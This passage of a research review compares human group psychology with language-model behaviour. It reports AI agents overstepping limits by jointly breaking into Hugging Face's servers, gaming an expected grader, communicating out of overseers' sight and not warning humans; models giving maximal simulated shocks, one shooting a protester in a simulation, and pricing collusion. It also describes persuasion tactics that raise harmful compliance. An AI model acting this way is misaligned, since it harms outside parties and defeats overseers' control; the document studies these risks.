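Favouritism can also affect which answers a model accepts. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. They measured how often a model dropped the answer it had given alone and adopted the wrong one. With no groups, this happened in 13.3 per cent of trials. The table shows what happened when the prompt described the participants as members of the model's own group or another one:

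| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The figures for human majorities (11.8 per cent) and the model's own family (16.4 per cent) did not differ reliably from 13.3 per cent. Soffer and colleagues compare their results with a 1990 experiment in which people adopted a wrong answer 32 per cent of the time without groups, 58 per cent when it came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from another. Models were therefore much less swayed by their own group than people were.

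The colour groups existed only in the prompt, but the models really were AI systems and belonged to the families named. One of the nine tasks was a text version of Solomon Asch's famous line-judging experiment, which a model could easily recognise. The others were ordinary science and logic questions.

*Truth or Tribe* (2026) replaces arbitrary labels with personas, characters that agents are prompted to play. Each agent chooses between an answer from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a different persona. According to Soffer and colleagues, agents in this study adopted wrong answers more often from similar peers. The choice looks less like a classic minimal-group experiment, and a similar character might also seem better informed, so the result is weaker evidence of pure group bias.

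Models differ from people most in how they respond to an ally who gives the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. In the models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority did not change conformity. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. An outsider who corrects a group of AI agents could therefore make the error more persistent.

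Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects. It cut conformity without groups to 6.7 per cent, and the makeup of the majority then made little difference. Describing the other participants as "safety-aligned" did not remove the group effects, and it made models more likely to adopt those participants' wrong answers.

### Loyalty or familiar style?

Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models favour text written by language models. Any shared identity here comes from what the model is, not from a group name in a prompt. Models also judge writing routinely, so this task is less likely to look like a psychology experiment than dividing points between Blue and Gold is.

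A model may prefer AI-written text because the style is familiar, rather than out of loyalty to other models. Models learn similar habits of phrasing and structure, so another model's text may read like its own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own output. Familiar style could explain both findings. To separate style from loyalty, researchers could swap the labels on human and AI text. A preference for the text labelled as AI-written would then suggest loyalty, and a preference for the text an AI actually wrote would suggest style.

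Soffer and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing the label alone, because multiple-choice answers leave little room for style. Models adopted the wrong answer 5.6 percentage points more often from AI majorities than from human ones, so being told that others are AI can influence their answers. But the gap between arbitrary colour groups was larger, at 12.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a special loyalty to other AI systems. Training may also have taught models to defer to humans, which would narrow the gap between AI and human majorities. Familiar style remains the simpler explanation for Laurito's finding, though these results don't rule out a small effect of shared identity.

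*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) divides 64 agents into two groups and has them allocate resources, much as Tajfel's boys did. It varies only what the agents believe about the other group. In one setting they know it consists of agents, and in the second the prompt describes it as entirely human. This removes any effect of writing style, but the task follows Tajfel's so closely that a model could recognise it.

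### Does threat turn favouritism into hostility?

In 2025, Suhaib Abdurahman and colleagues reported that realistic threat, meaning danger to a group's safety or resources, drove conflict between groups of simulated agents. Such agents typically play human characters, so their hostility may reflect the model's predictions of how threatened people behave, whether or not it recognises a particular experiment.

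Chen found no such consistent effect across the models after the other group had excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. GPT-4o then favoured its own group by 2.4 points more, and GPT-5.1 by 2.0 points less. GPT-6 Astra reported a much stronger attachment to its group but treated members it had never met exactly as before.

Many agents preferred to leave their group. When Chen added a neutral third group and required agents to give up 3 of 10 points if they switched, every GPT-4.1 and Astra agent under attack switched, although none had said it would. Most agents that left joined the neutral group.

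The two results may differ because Chen's agents could refuse to give points but couldn't take them away, so Chen's test can't measure a wish to harm. Lee's agents could criticise and gossip, but rarely did under the neutral prompt. When Lee told them the groups were rivals, Qwen3 gossiped more, and did so 7.4 percentage points more often when dealing with members of the other group. Halevy's game, in which players can help their own group with or without hurting the other, would be a better test of hostility in models.

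Lee also tested scarcity by limiting each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. Average bias did not rise significantly in any model either. But the simulation turned any further offers into neutral remarks, which gave the agents fewer opportunities to favour their own group. The groups also weren't competing for a prize, unlike the boys in Sherif's summer camps.

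Training can make language models more or less hostile towards other groups. The Tech Policy Press article *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* reports that chatbots trained with human feedback wrote less hostile sentences about other groups than models without this training. Hu and colleagues found that models became roughly five times more hostile towards an unspecified out-group after further training on partisan text.

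### Which human findings reappear?

The models reproduce some well-known findings about human groups but not others:

| Finding in people | Result in models |
|---|---|
| A meaningless label produces favouritism | Yes in most models, but hardly at all in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| People favour their own group without attacking the other | Yes under neutral prompts |
| Scarcity increases favouritism | Not in Lee's test |
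| A wrong answer is more persuasive from one's own group | Yes, but the effect is much smaller |
| One correct ally greatly reduces conformity | No |
| Betrayal by one's own group weakens attachment to it | Yes in all the models Chen tested |
| People judge a cheat in their own group more harshly than an outsider who cheats | No, and several models were more lenient |
| Members of a poor group move to a richer one when they can | No, at most 8 per cent did |

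Chen's betrayed agents mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and did not give them to the other group. An apology or the return of stolen points restored some of their attachment, but a public reprimand of the culprits by the rest of the group usually restored more. This fits Chen's view that agents respond to what the group does. The victims still gave the culprits almost nothing.

Agents in poor groups usually said they stayed because other members had returned their support. But agents running on some models left when a richer group invited them to join. All the GPT-4o-mini agents accepted, compared with at most 3 per cent of the agents running on each of six of the stronger OpenAI models.

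## Do language models carry out orders to harm?

Some language models will give a simulated person the strongest electric shock when an experimenter tells them to, while others refuse after one or two mild ones. Models also comply more often when a request comes from a superior or has an expert's backing. The reason is harder to establish because developers train models to follow instructions from almost anyone, so a model that gives the shocks may not be responding to authority at all.

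### A model in the teacher's chair

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model played the teacher, Alice. Fixed scripts supplied the lines of the experimenter and the learner, Bob.

Bob has to repeat pairs of words. Whenever he gets one wrong, the experimenter tells Alice to shock him by pressing the next of 12 numbered buttons. Bob calls the first two shocks barely perceptible, says "ouch" at the fifth and begs to stop at the ninth. After the eleventh he goes silent, and the experimenter counts his silence as a wrong answer, as Milgram's did. If Alice refuses, the experimenter can insist, but only five times per trial. The next refusal ends the trial.

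Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran every model 30 times in each of eight versions, which makes 2,640 trials. The versions combined three changes to the procedure:

- The software deleted the model's comments from the record of the conversation, so that the model saw only its earlier decisions.
- The software pressed every other button itself and recorded the press as the model's own.
- The experimenter's last prod was a threat to shut the model down, instead of a statement that it had no choice.

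The version closest to Milgram's made none of these changes. The table adds up the results for each model.

| Model | Final shock, all versions (of 240 trials) | Final shock, closest version (of 30) | Average last button, closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 230 (96%) | 28 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3n | 202 (84%) | 15 | 10.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 183 (76%) | 20 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74 (31%) | 0 | 7.4 |
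| gpt-oss-120b | 61 (25%) | 1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 (12%) | 0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 (5%) | 0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7 (3%) | 0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 3 (1%) | 0 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 (0.4%) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

The language models that Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested gave the final shock in 30 per cent of all trials and in 20 per cent of those closest to Milgram's, compared with 65 per cent of the men in Milgram's first experiment. Three models gave 63 of the 65 final shocks in the closest version. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock, which is true of each model's most obedient trial, since ten of the 11 gave the final shock at least once, but misleading about what the models usually did.

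The overall percentage depends on which models the researchers chose, so the differences between models are more informative. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, because Mistral-Small is about as large as LFM2 but almost never gave the final shock. Training is the more likely cause. Even the models that stopped early had usually hurt Bob first. On average, the last button Kimi pressed was the fifth, when Bob says "ouch".

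### Doubts that disappear

Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models, like Milgram's participants, voiced distress while complying, though the researchers have not yet counted how often.

They did record when each model first refused, which gives some idea of the conflict. In trials where LFM2 refused, its first refusal came at about the ninth button on average, around the point where Bob begs to stop. One or two prods were usually enough to get it to continue to the end. In at least one trial, gpt-oss-20B refused to press the first button and later gave the final shock, so a first refusal is poor evidence that a model will stop. Gemma, by contrast, never refused in three of the eight versions.

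Deleting the models' comments raised the share of trials that ended in the final shock from 25 to 36 per cent, with increases in nine of the 11 models. DeepSeek changed most. It gave the final shock in 18 of 30 trials when its comments were deleted, but never in an otherwise identical version that kept them.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in the text they are given. If the software deletes the comments, what remains is a row of button presses with hardly any sign of hesitation, and the easiest continuation is another press. Anil and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that models complied with harmful requests more often when given more examples of compliance. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a more direct test that would also hide the earlier presses, but they have not run it.

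This matters outside the laboratory because the software that runs AI agents often shortens their records to save money or space. An agent that objected to the first steps of a harmful task could carry on with no record of its objections. Pihlakas and Dagohoy recommend keeping these objections in the record.

The other two changes are harder to interpret. Automatic presses raised the rate of final shocks from 26 to 35 per cent, as we would expect if models continue a pattern. But they also cut the model's decisions from 12 to six, giving it fewer chances to refuse. The threat of shutdown made almost no difference (31 per cent with it, 30 without), though a model received the threat only after refusing five times in one trial, so models that complied readily were never threatened.

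### Refusals that the software threw away

The model had to begin each answer with a word stating whether it had pressed the button or refused. If the software couldn't find a decision, it discarded the answer and asked again, up to ten times. It discarded between 32 and 62 per cent of the two gpt-oss models' answers, depending on the version. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, though they haven't checked.

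If they are right, the software turned some refusals into shocks. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 50 per cent of a model's answers are refusals in the wrong format, 20 per cent are refusals in the right format and 30 per cent are presses. The software ignores the wrongly formatted refusals and prompts the model again, so it records a press in 30 of every 50 answers it accepts, or 60 per cent, although the model tried to refuse in 70 per cent of all its answers.

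Milgram's experimenter also got some people to continue after they refused, but he knew they had refused. Software that treats a model's objection as a formatting error can cause harm that its programmer didn't intend, even though the model objected.

### The Haifa experiment

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, found much more compliance. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, he describes putting AI agents through a digital version of Milgram's experiment 80 times. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, the Chinese open model Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT. Seventy-nine per cent of them continued to 450 volts.

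Ben-Zion didn't tell CTech which model versions he used or how far each one went. Kimi's result would be especially useful, because Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in 240 trials run by Pihlakas and Dagohoy. Ben-Zion's 79 per cent isn't clearly higher than Milgram's 65 per cent, since Milgram tested only 40 men and Ben-Zion made only 80 runs. Repeated runs of a model also vary less than the same number of people.

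One detail of the procedure may have raised the figure. When a model refused by saying it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, but didn't tell it what to decide. A model responding as a human volunteer in a famous experiment may simply predict what such a volunteer would do, and most of Milgram's volunteers continued to the end of the experiment.

Afterwards the researchers asked the agents to judge their own actions. The agents rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they knew they had done wrong. The ratings he describes show only that the agents considered stronger shocks worse, and they could still have thought the research justified all of them. If the agents did consider the final shock wrong, they resemble people, who judge an act more strictly from outside a situation than while they are in it.

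### Superiors, experts and small first steps

A study that researchers presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 varied rank, whereas neither of these experiments changed who gave the orders. According to Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the researchers cast pairs of AI agents as superiors and subordinates, such as managers and employees, and let them talk for 10 to 15 exchanges. They generated hundreds of conversations with each of six models, including versions of ChatGPT and Llama.

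The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade and complied more often with harmful requests. They also adapted their wording to their superiors' and said "we" less often, as people of lower rank do. Some of these effects were subtle, and the requests counted as harmful included minor ones, such as telling a dirty joke. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told Science News that the models are copying the dynamics of real conversations.

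This is better evidence about authority than a high rate of shocks, because the agents differed in rank. But the prompt also told each model which part to play. A model that plays a junior employee convincingly will defer to the manager, but that doesn't necessarily mean it defers to its real users. Campedelli and colleagues had given models the roles of guard and prisoner in 2024 and found antisocial behaviour even when the prompt gave nobody an unpleasant personality.

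Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested persuasion without assigning any roles. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance in 28,000 conversations. Half the requests used one of seven persuasion techniques known to work on people, and the rest were similar but used none. Overall, the techniques raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

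The model complied with the request for an insult 72 per cent of the time when the request came with an endorsement from a famous AI expert, and 32 per cent when the endorsement came from someone who knew nothing about AI. When the model had first agreed to a milder insult, compliance rose from 19 to 100 per cent. This fits the suspicion that Milgram's small increases in voltage helped keep participants obeying. Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps also made AI agents more likely to complete it, by 16 per cent on average.

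The insult experiment has no victim, since the user asks for the insult and in most versions says it is welcome. The expert only assures the user that the model will help and doesn't give an order, so the model may be relying on the expert's knowledge instead of obeying a command. Meincke and colleagues also warn that other models responded differently to particular techniques. They published an expanded study in May 2026 and treat the 2025 results as preliminary.

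### Giving the dishonest work to a machine

An obedient machine may also change the behaviour of the person giving the orders. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and their colleagues studied this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. In the basic task, people earned more money for reporting a higher die roll, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the result themselves, while others delegated the report to a machine.

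Köbis says in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* that people are more willing to behave unethically when they can delegate to a machine, especially when they "don't have to say it outright". Participants cheated more when they could give the machine a general goal, such as making a profit, than when they had to write explicit rules for it. A vague goal lets a person benefit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. Bandura would recognise this as displacing responsibility, though here onto a subordinate instead of a superior.

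The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. People didn't consistently request more cheating from the models than from the humans, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often. Safeguards helped most when they explicitly prohibited cheating in that particular task, but even then they usually reduced cheating without eliminating it.

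The comparison between human and machine agents bears on large-scale harm because anyone who organises such harm has always needed other people to agree to take part. The policemen who refused at Józefów were too few to save the victims, but an organiser whose subordinates are machines may not face even that much resistance. Lying about a die roll is a trivial offence, though, and a human agent who refuses to do it might still take part in something worse.

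### Obedience or something simpler?

A model could be repeating Milgram's result from memory. Pihlakas and Dagohoy changed the names and the number of switches but kept the shocks, the word pairs and the escalating prods, and they don't report checking whether the models recognised the experiment. Their results still count against simple imitation. A model that copied Milgram's result would continue to the end about two-thirds of the time, as his participants did, and rarely stop near the start. MiniMax usually stopped within the first few switches, and LFM2 almost always continued to the end. Recognising the experiment could still have affected the models in other ways.

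Models might also press the buttons because they treat Bob as fictional. Pressing a button only produces more text, and a model writing a crime story has no reason to spare the victim. Milgram's experiments raise the same problem, because some participants doubted that the shocks were real. Researchers could test this explanation by giving an agent a tool that appears to have real effects and varying how realistic the surroundings are.

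The simplest explanation is that post-training rewards models for doing what they are told. If so, a model might give the same shocks at the request of a child or a stranger. Milgram ran a version in which participants chose the shock level themselves. None of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's eight versions does this, or has someone without authority give the instructions. Their results therefore measure compliance in general, and obedience to authority may be only part of it.

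None of these experiments separates obedience from engaged followership, which means acting out of belief in the authority's cause. Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experimenter always begins by saying that the shocks support the learner's memory and ends with a plain order or a threat. As in Burger's study, only the most reluctant participants receive the last prod. LFM2's behavior does look different from that of Burger's participants. When its comments were preserved, presses were automatic and there was no threat of shutdown, it gave the final shock in all 30 trials. In at least one trial, it did so only after all five prods, the last of which was an order. Everyone in Burger's study who received the equivalent prod refused.

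Meincke and colleagues come closest to testing identification. When the user said they felt like family with the model, the model agreed to give the insult 47 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent otherwise. But that request appealed to closeness with the user rather than belief in a cause. The result also doesn't show whether identification works better than authority, because the two comparisons started from very different levels of compliance.

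A better experiment would give each group of runs a different prod, as Haslam, Reicher and Birney did with people. It could also vary whether the model is told that it shares the experimenter's aims. Evidence from inside the models would help too. Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model's internal representation of desperation can cause it to cheat or blackmail someone. Researchers could look for a similar representation of deference and see whether weakening it reduces the number of shocks.

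### The newest models

The strongest current models are largely missing from this evidence. Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested only open-weight models, with the hosting company's content filters switched off, and warn that their findings may not apply to closed models or to products with filters. Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already ageing at the time.

A newer experiment did include recent models, although it gave no orders to harm anyone. *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes how researchers put five models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. The table shows how often each model fired in two of the scenarios:

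| Model | A protester blocks the door | A man beats a worker with a bat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0 | 20 of 30 |
| Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Astra 6.2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6's shooting of the protester is more worrying than Gemini's shooting of the man with the bat, because the protester threatened nobody and the robot only had a parcel to deliver. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 to justify the shooting, it called its choice an unnecessary escalation. Gemini's shooting could be a defence of the worker, though the researchers noted that Gemini had not tried all its other options. Opus 5.5 abandoned the delivery and tried to contact the emergency services, while Fable 5.2 tried to restrain the attacker.

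The researchers also varied what they told the models. GPT-5.6 shot the man with the bat in seven of ten runs when its only instruction was to deliver the parcel, but in one of ten when it was told that the scene was a simulation. If it had fired because it thought the victims were fictional, being told this should not have made it shoot less often. One explanation is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. If so, experiments as recognisable as Milgram's could make some models look less willing to do harm than they are.

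## Do groups of AI agents do harm together?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone on a test. The attack is the clearest case so far of AI agents doing harm as a group. The models involved had already cheated by themselves during training, so the attack doesn't show that well-behaved agents start behaving badly in groups. The group still mattered, because agents could pool what they found and very few of them objected.

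### The message board

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked.

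Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, one agent concluded that it couldn't complete its task as instructed, and left a note on a system it shared with other agents, asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents could produce the right answer to any of the tasks. But they assumed that a grader would also read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

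Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and far more computing budget left. The newer agent gave out about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had at some point received work that originated with it. It was therefore an important coordinator, but it didn't command the whole group. The agents also adopted rules for sharing equipment that let an agent own a job, put it on hold or veto it.

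Some agents gave up their chance of passing to help the others. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task, because they expected the grader to fail it. Recruiters asked poisoned agents, and agents with little budget left, to try experiments that would probably end their attempt. One poisoned agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. A second agent told it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and the result could help hundreds. The first wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, but it appears to have eventually agreed.

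The agent that first proposed a risky way of gathering information about the grader was less generous. It deleted its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk too high. But Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riders like those in Choi and Bowles's model of early war, who leave the common work to others and still enjoy the benefits. This can be explained without evolution, because about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI says it trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

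### Why they joined the attack

Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. Then one of them showed that it could get data out of the company's servers, and within hours the proportion rose above 90 per cent. Some of the 1,200 agents had already stopped running and had no chance to join. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

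Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
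| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to learn how the grader worked rather than to steal answers. But they didn't have time to check the sorting closely, and they add that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. An agent's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what influenced it, so an agent could have followed the others without mentioning them.

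None of the listed reasons is hostility to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents seem to have treated the company as a place that might hold useful information. In this respect, the nearest human comparison is the slave owners and colonists who wanted labour or land and felt no particular anger at the people they harmed.

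The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Nobody had ordered most of them to take part, and an agent that stayed out faced no punishment.

### The few that objected

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that came across signs of the attack, called it malicious and decided to keep away. Another decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access to look around. Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

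In one case an objection did stop an agent from sending an email. The agent was considering writing to the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had itself found the stolen passwords and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so it was willing to help break into a company but not to manipulate a person.

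This veto worked because the first agent asked and then waited for an answer. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as permission. Wijk and colleagues report no veto of the attack as a whole.

No agent warned a human, either. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and others said they had no way to report anything. They didn't look for one, although agents in the same group had gained access to another company's servers. Some treated the message board as the proper authority and reported problems there instead.

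These counts could be wrong. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. OpenAI also set the range of dates and could remove confidential details from the report. The questions it agreed on with the investigators did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

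### Conformity, a shared goal or copies of one model?

The attack may have happened because the agents followed each other, because they all had the same problem to solve, or because they were copies of one model that made the same choice many times.

There is strong evidence that the agents shared a problem. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. One of the investigators wrote a post about the attack for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy suggested that a system trying very hard to finish a task may simply find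 communication and concealment useful.

Even the sacrifices partly fit this explanation, because most of the known volunteers expected to fail anyway. But a shared problem doesn't explain why an agent would put effort into helping when, by its own account, it gained nothing. OpenAI's training offers a better explanation. The company rewarded agents for working together through an official channel, and some learned to improvise their own. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply.

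The evidence for conformity is weaker. Some agents mentioned what their peers were doing, and those that arrived during the attack joined very quickly. But the big increase in participation came just after one agent had shown that the attack worked, which gave the others a practical reason to join. As more agents joined, each newcomer also saw more of them taking part, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two influences.

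Several details suggest it mattered that the agents were copies. Two of them invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, the second apparently without knowing of the first. Agents also understood messages from each other that seemed far too short for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest they could do this because they were the same or similar models doing similar tasks. If so, hundreds of agents may have accepted the argument for joining because they shared a model that found it persuasive, rather than because the crowd swayed them.

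The most plausible account combines these explanations. Agents turned to the board because their tasks were impossible, training had made them persistent and cooperative, and because they were similar, an argument that convinced one usually convinced the rest. Researchers could separate these influences by rerunning the test with the board's messages hidden, with messages in which the other agents refuse, or with a mix of models from different developers. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with the model that led the attack, and OpenAI says it has withdrawn the model even from its own researchers.

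The agents could misbehave without a group. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. The board made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone, partly because certain experiments needed one agent to give up its own attempt and others to read the result.

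OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept fully, because its own report describes agents leaving each other messages in May. The company has better evidence that the test conditions mattered. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers use, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems, though this result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments.

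### Why copies are not a crowd

In Granovetter's threshold model, each member of a crowd joins in after seeing a certain number of others act, and this threshold varies from person to person. Copies of one AI model in the same situation should have similar thresholds. If 99 copies each join after seeing one other agent act, a single agent that starts for its own reasons brings in all of them. If each copy needs to see two agents act, none of them follows. A slight change to the model's training or instructions could shift every copy's threshold at once, while someone trying to calm a human crowd would have to persuade its members separately.

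In a large group, at least one agent is also very likely to start misbehaving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent with an impossible task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting up a forbidden message board. A tester who ran that agent 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Among 10,000 such agents, at least one would almost certainly do it. A model can therefore look safe when researchers test one agent at a time and still cause trouble in a large group, even if each agent behaves no worse in the group than it does alone.

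Copies of an AI agent make poor critics of one another for a similar reason. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If they all make the same mistakes, all ten will miss it 30 per cent of the time.

Real copies fall between these extremes. The agents on the board had different tasks, budgets and histories, and a language model's output is partly random. That is presumably why one refused to join an attack that hundreds of other copies of the same model had accepted.

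Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, show how shared errors affect people. They put 600 participants into groups of four to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, though they had been told it might not be, and everyone saw the others' previous estimates. In some groups, the software slightly altered these estimates before displaying them, either differently for each reader or in the same way for all readers.

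With separate alterations, four people each read three estimates, so there are 12 independent errors, which can partly cancel out. Sharing the alterations leaves only four errors and makes the variance of the average error three times as large. Groups with shared errors spent more rounds agreeing on a wrong temperature. The numbers they followed were wrong in the same direction, but they didn't follow each other more closely than the other groups did.

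The belief on the board in a strict grader looks like an error of this kind, since agents passed it on to newcomers as established fact. Yet the same agents corrected other mistakes. One agent predicted when their systems would next restart, and others quickly rejected the prediction after it failed. They may have corrected that mistake because they could watch the restarts. The grader ran only after an agent had finished, so they had almost no way to find out that they were wrong about it.

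Agents aren't always as vulnerable to shared errors as people are. When Salahshour and colleagues gave the temperature task to GPT agents, the altered messages made them less confident but didn't harm their judgement as much as people's. A model may rely more easily on a thermometer reading than on its own guess about how somebody will grade it.

### Experiments on agents in groups

The conformity experiments by Soffer and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter among AI agents often has little influence. A determined minority can have more, as a 2025 experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues showed. They paired language-model agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Whole populations settled on one name, although each agent could see only its own encounters. Some populations came to favour particular names even when the agents had shown no preference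 individually, which is good evidence that a group can have a bias its members lack. When the researchers added enough agents that always used a different name, everyone else switched. Such a minority could pull a group away from harm or towards it. At Hugging Face, the agent that refused kept away, so it had little chance of persuading anyone.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that instructing some of the agents in a group to behave well can increase harm. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, compares the agents to patients who learn to express remorse without changing what they do. The paper's four studies used 1,584 simulated conversations in total. In the first, Fukui varied how many agents in a group of ten had instructions to behave safely and ethically, then scored the group on an index of "collective pathology". The paper's examples of this include suppressing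 dissent and violating other members' boundaries.

More agents with these instructions meant much less pathology in English (an effect size of −1.84, on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*) but more in Japanese (+0.77). Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire". Of the 16 languages tested, eight showed the intended benefit, and the other eight showed either no effect or more pathology.

Another study tried to reduce conformity by giving some agents instructions that stressed individuality. Conformity stayed above 84 per cent, and the agents given those instructions became the main source of the pathology and of what Fukui calls dissociation, a gap between what agents express and how they behave. If this result holds up, appointing a few agents as a group's conscience could be a poor safeguard.

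There are good reasons to doubt that it will. The Japanese result has a p-value of 0.038, and a common correction for testing two languages would require one below 0.025. When Fukui repeated the test with three model families, the benefit in English appeared in all of them, but the reversal depended on the model. Fukui registered the studies in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. But Fukui constructed both indices, and words such as "pathology" and "dissociation" make them sound more like clinical diagnoses than they are. An agent told to stand apart from its group may write more of what the index counts without doing more harm. The agents only talked, so the studies don't show whether such instructions would have kept any agent from joining the attack on Hugging Face.

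### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents can also harm outsiders without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models could see past prices and were instructed to maximize long-run profit. Nobody told them to cooperate with their rivals, but they soon charged buyers more than they would have under normal competition. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more they charged.

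A simple example shows why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two sellers can each charge a high price or a low one:

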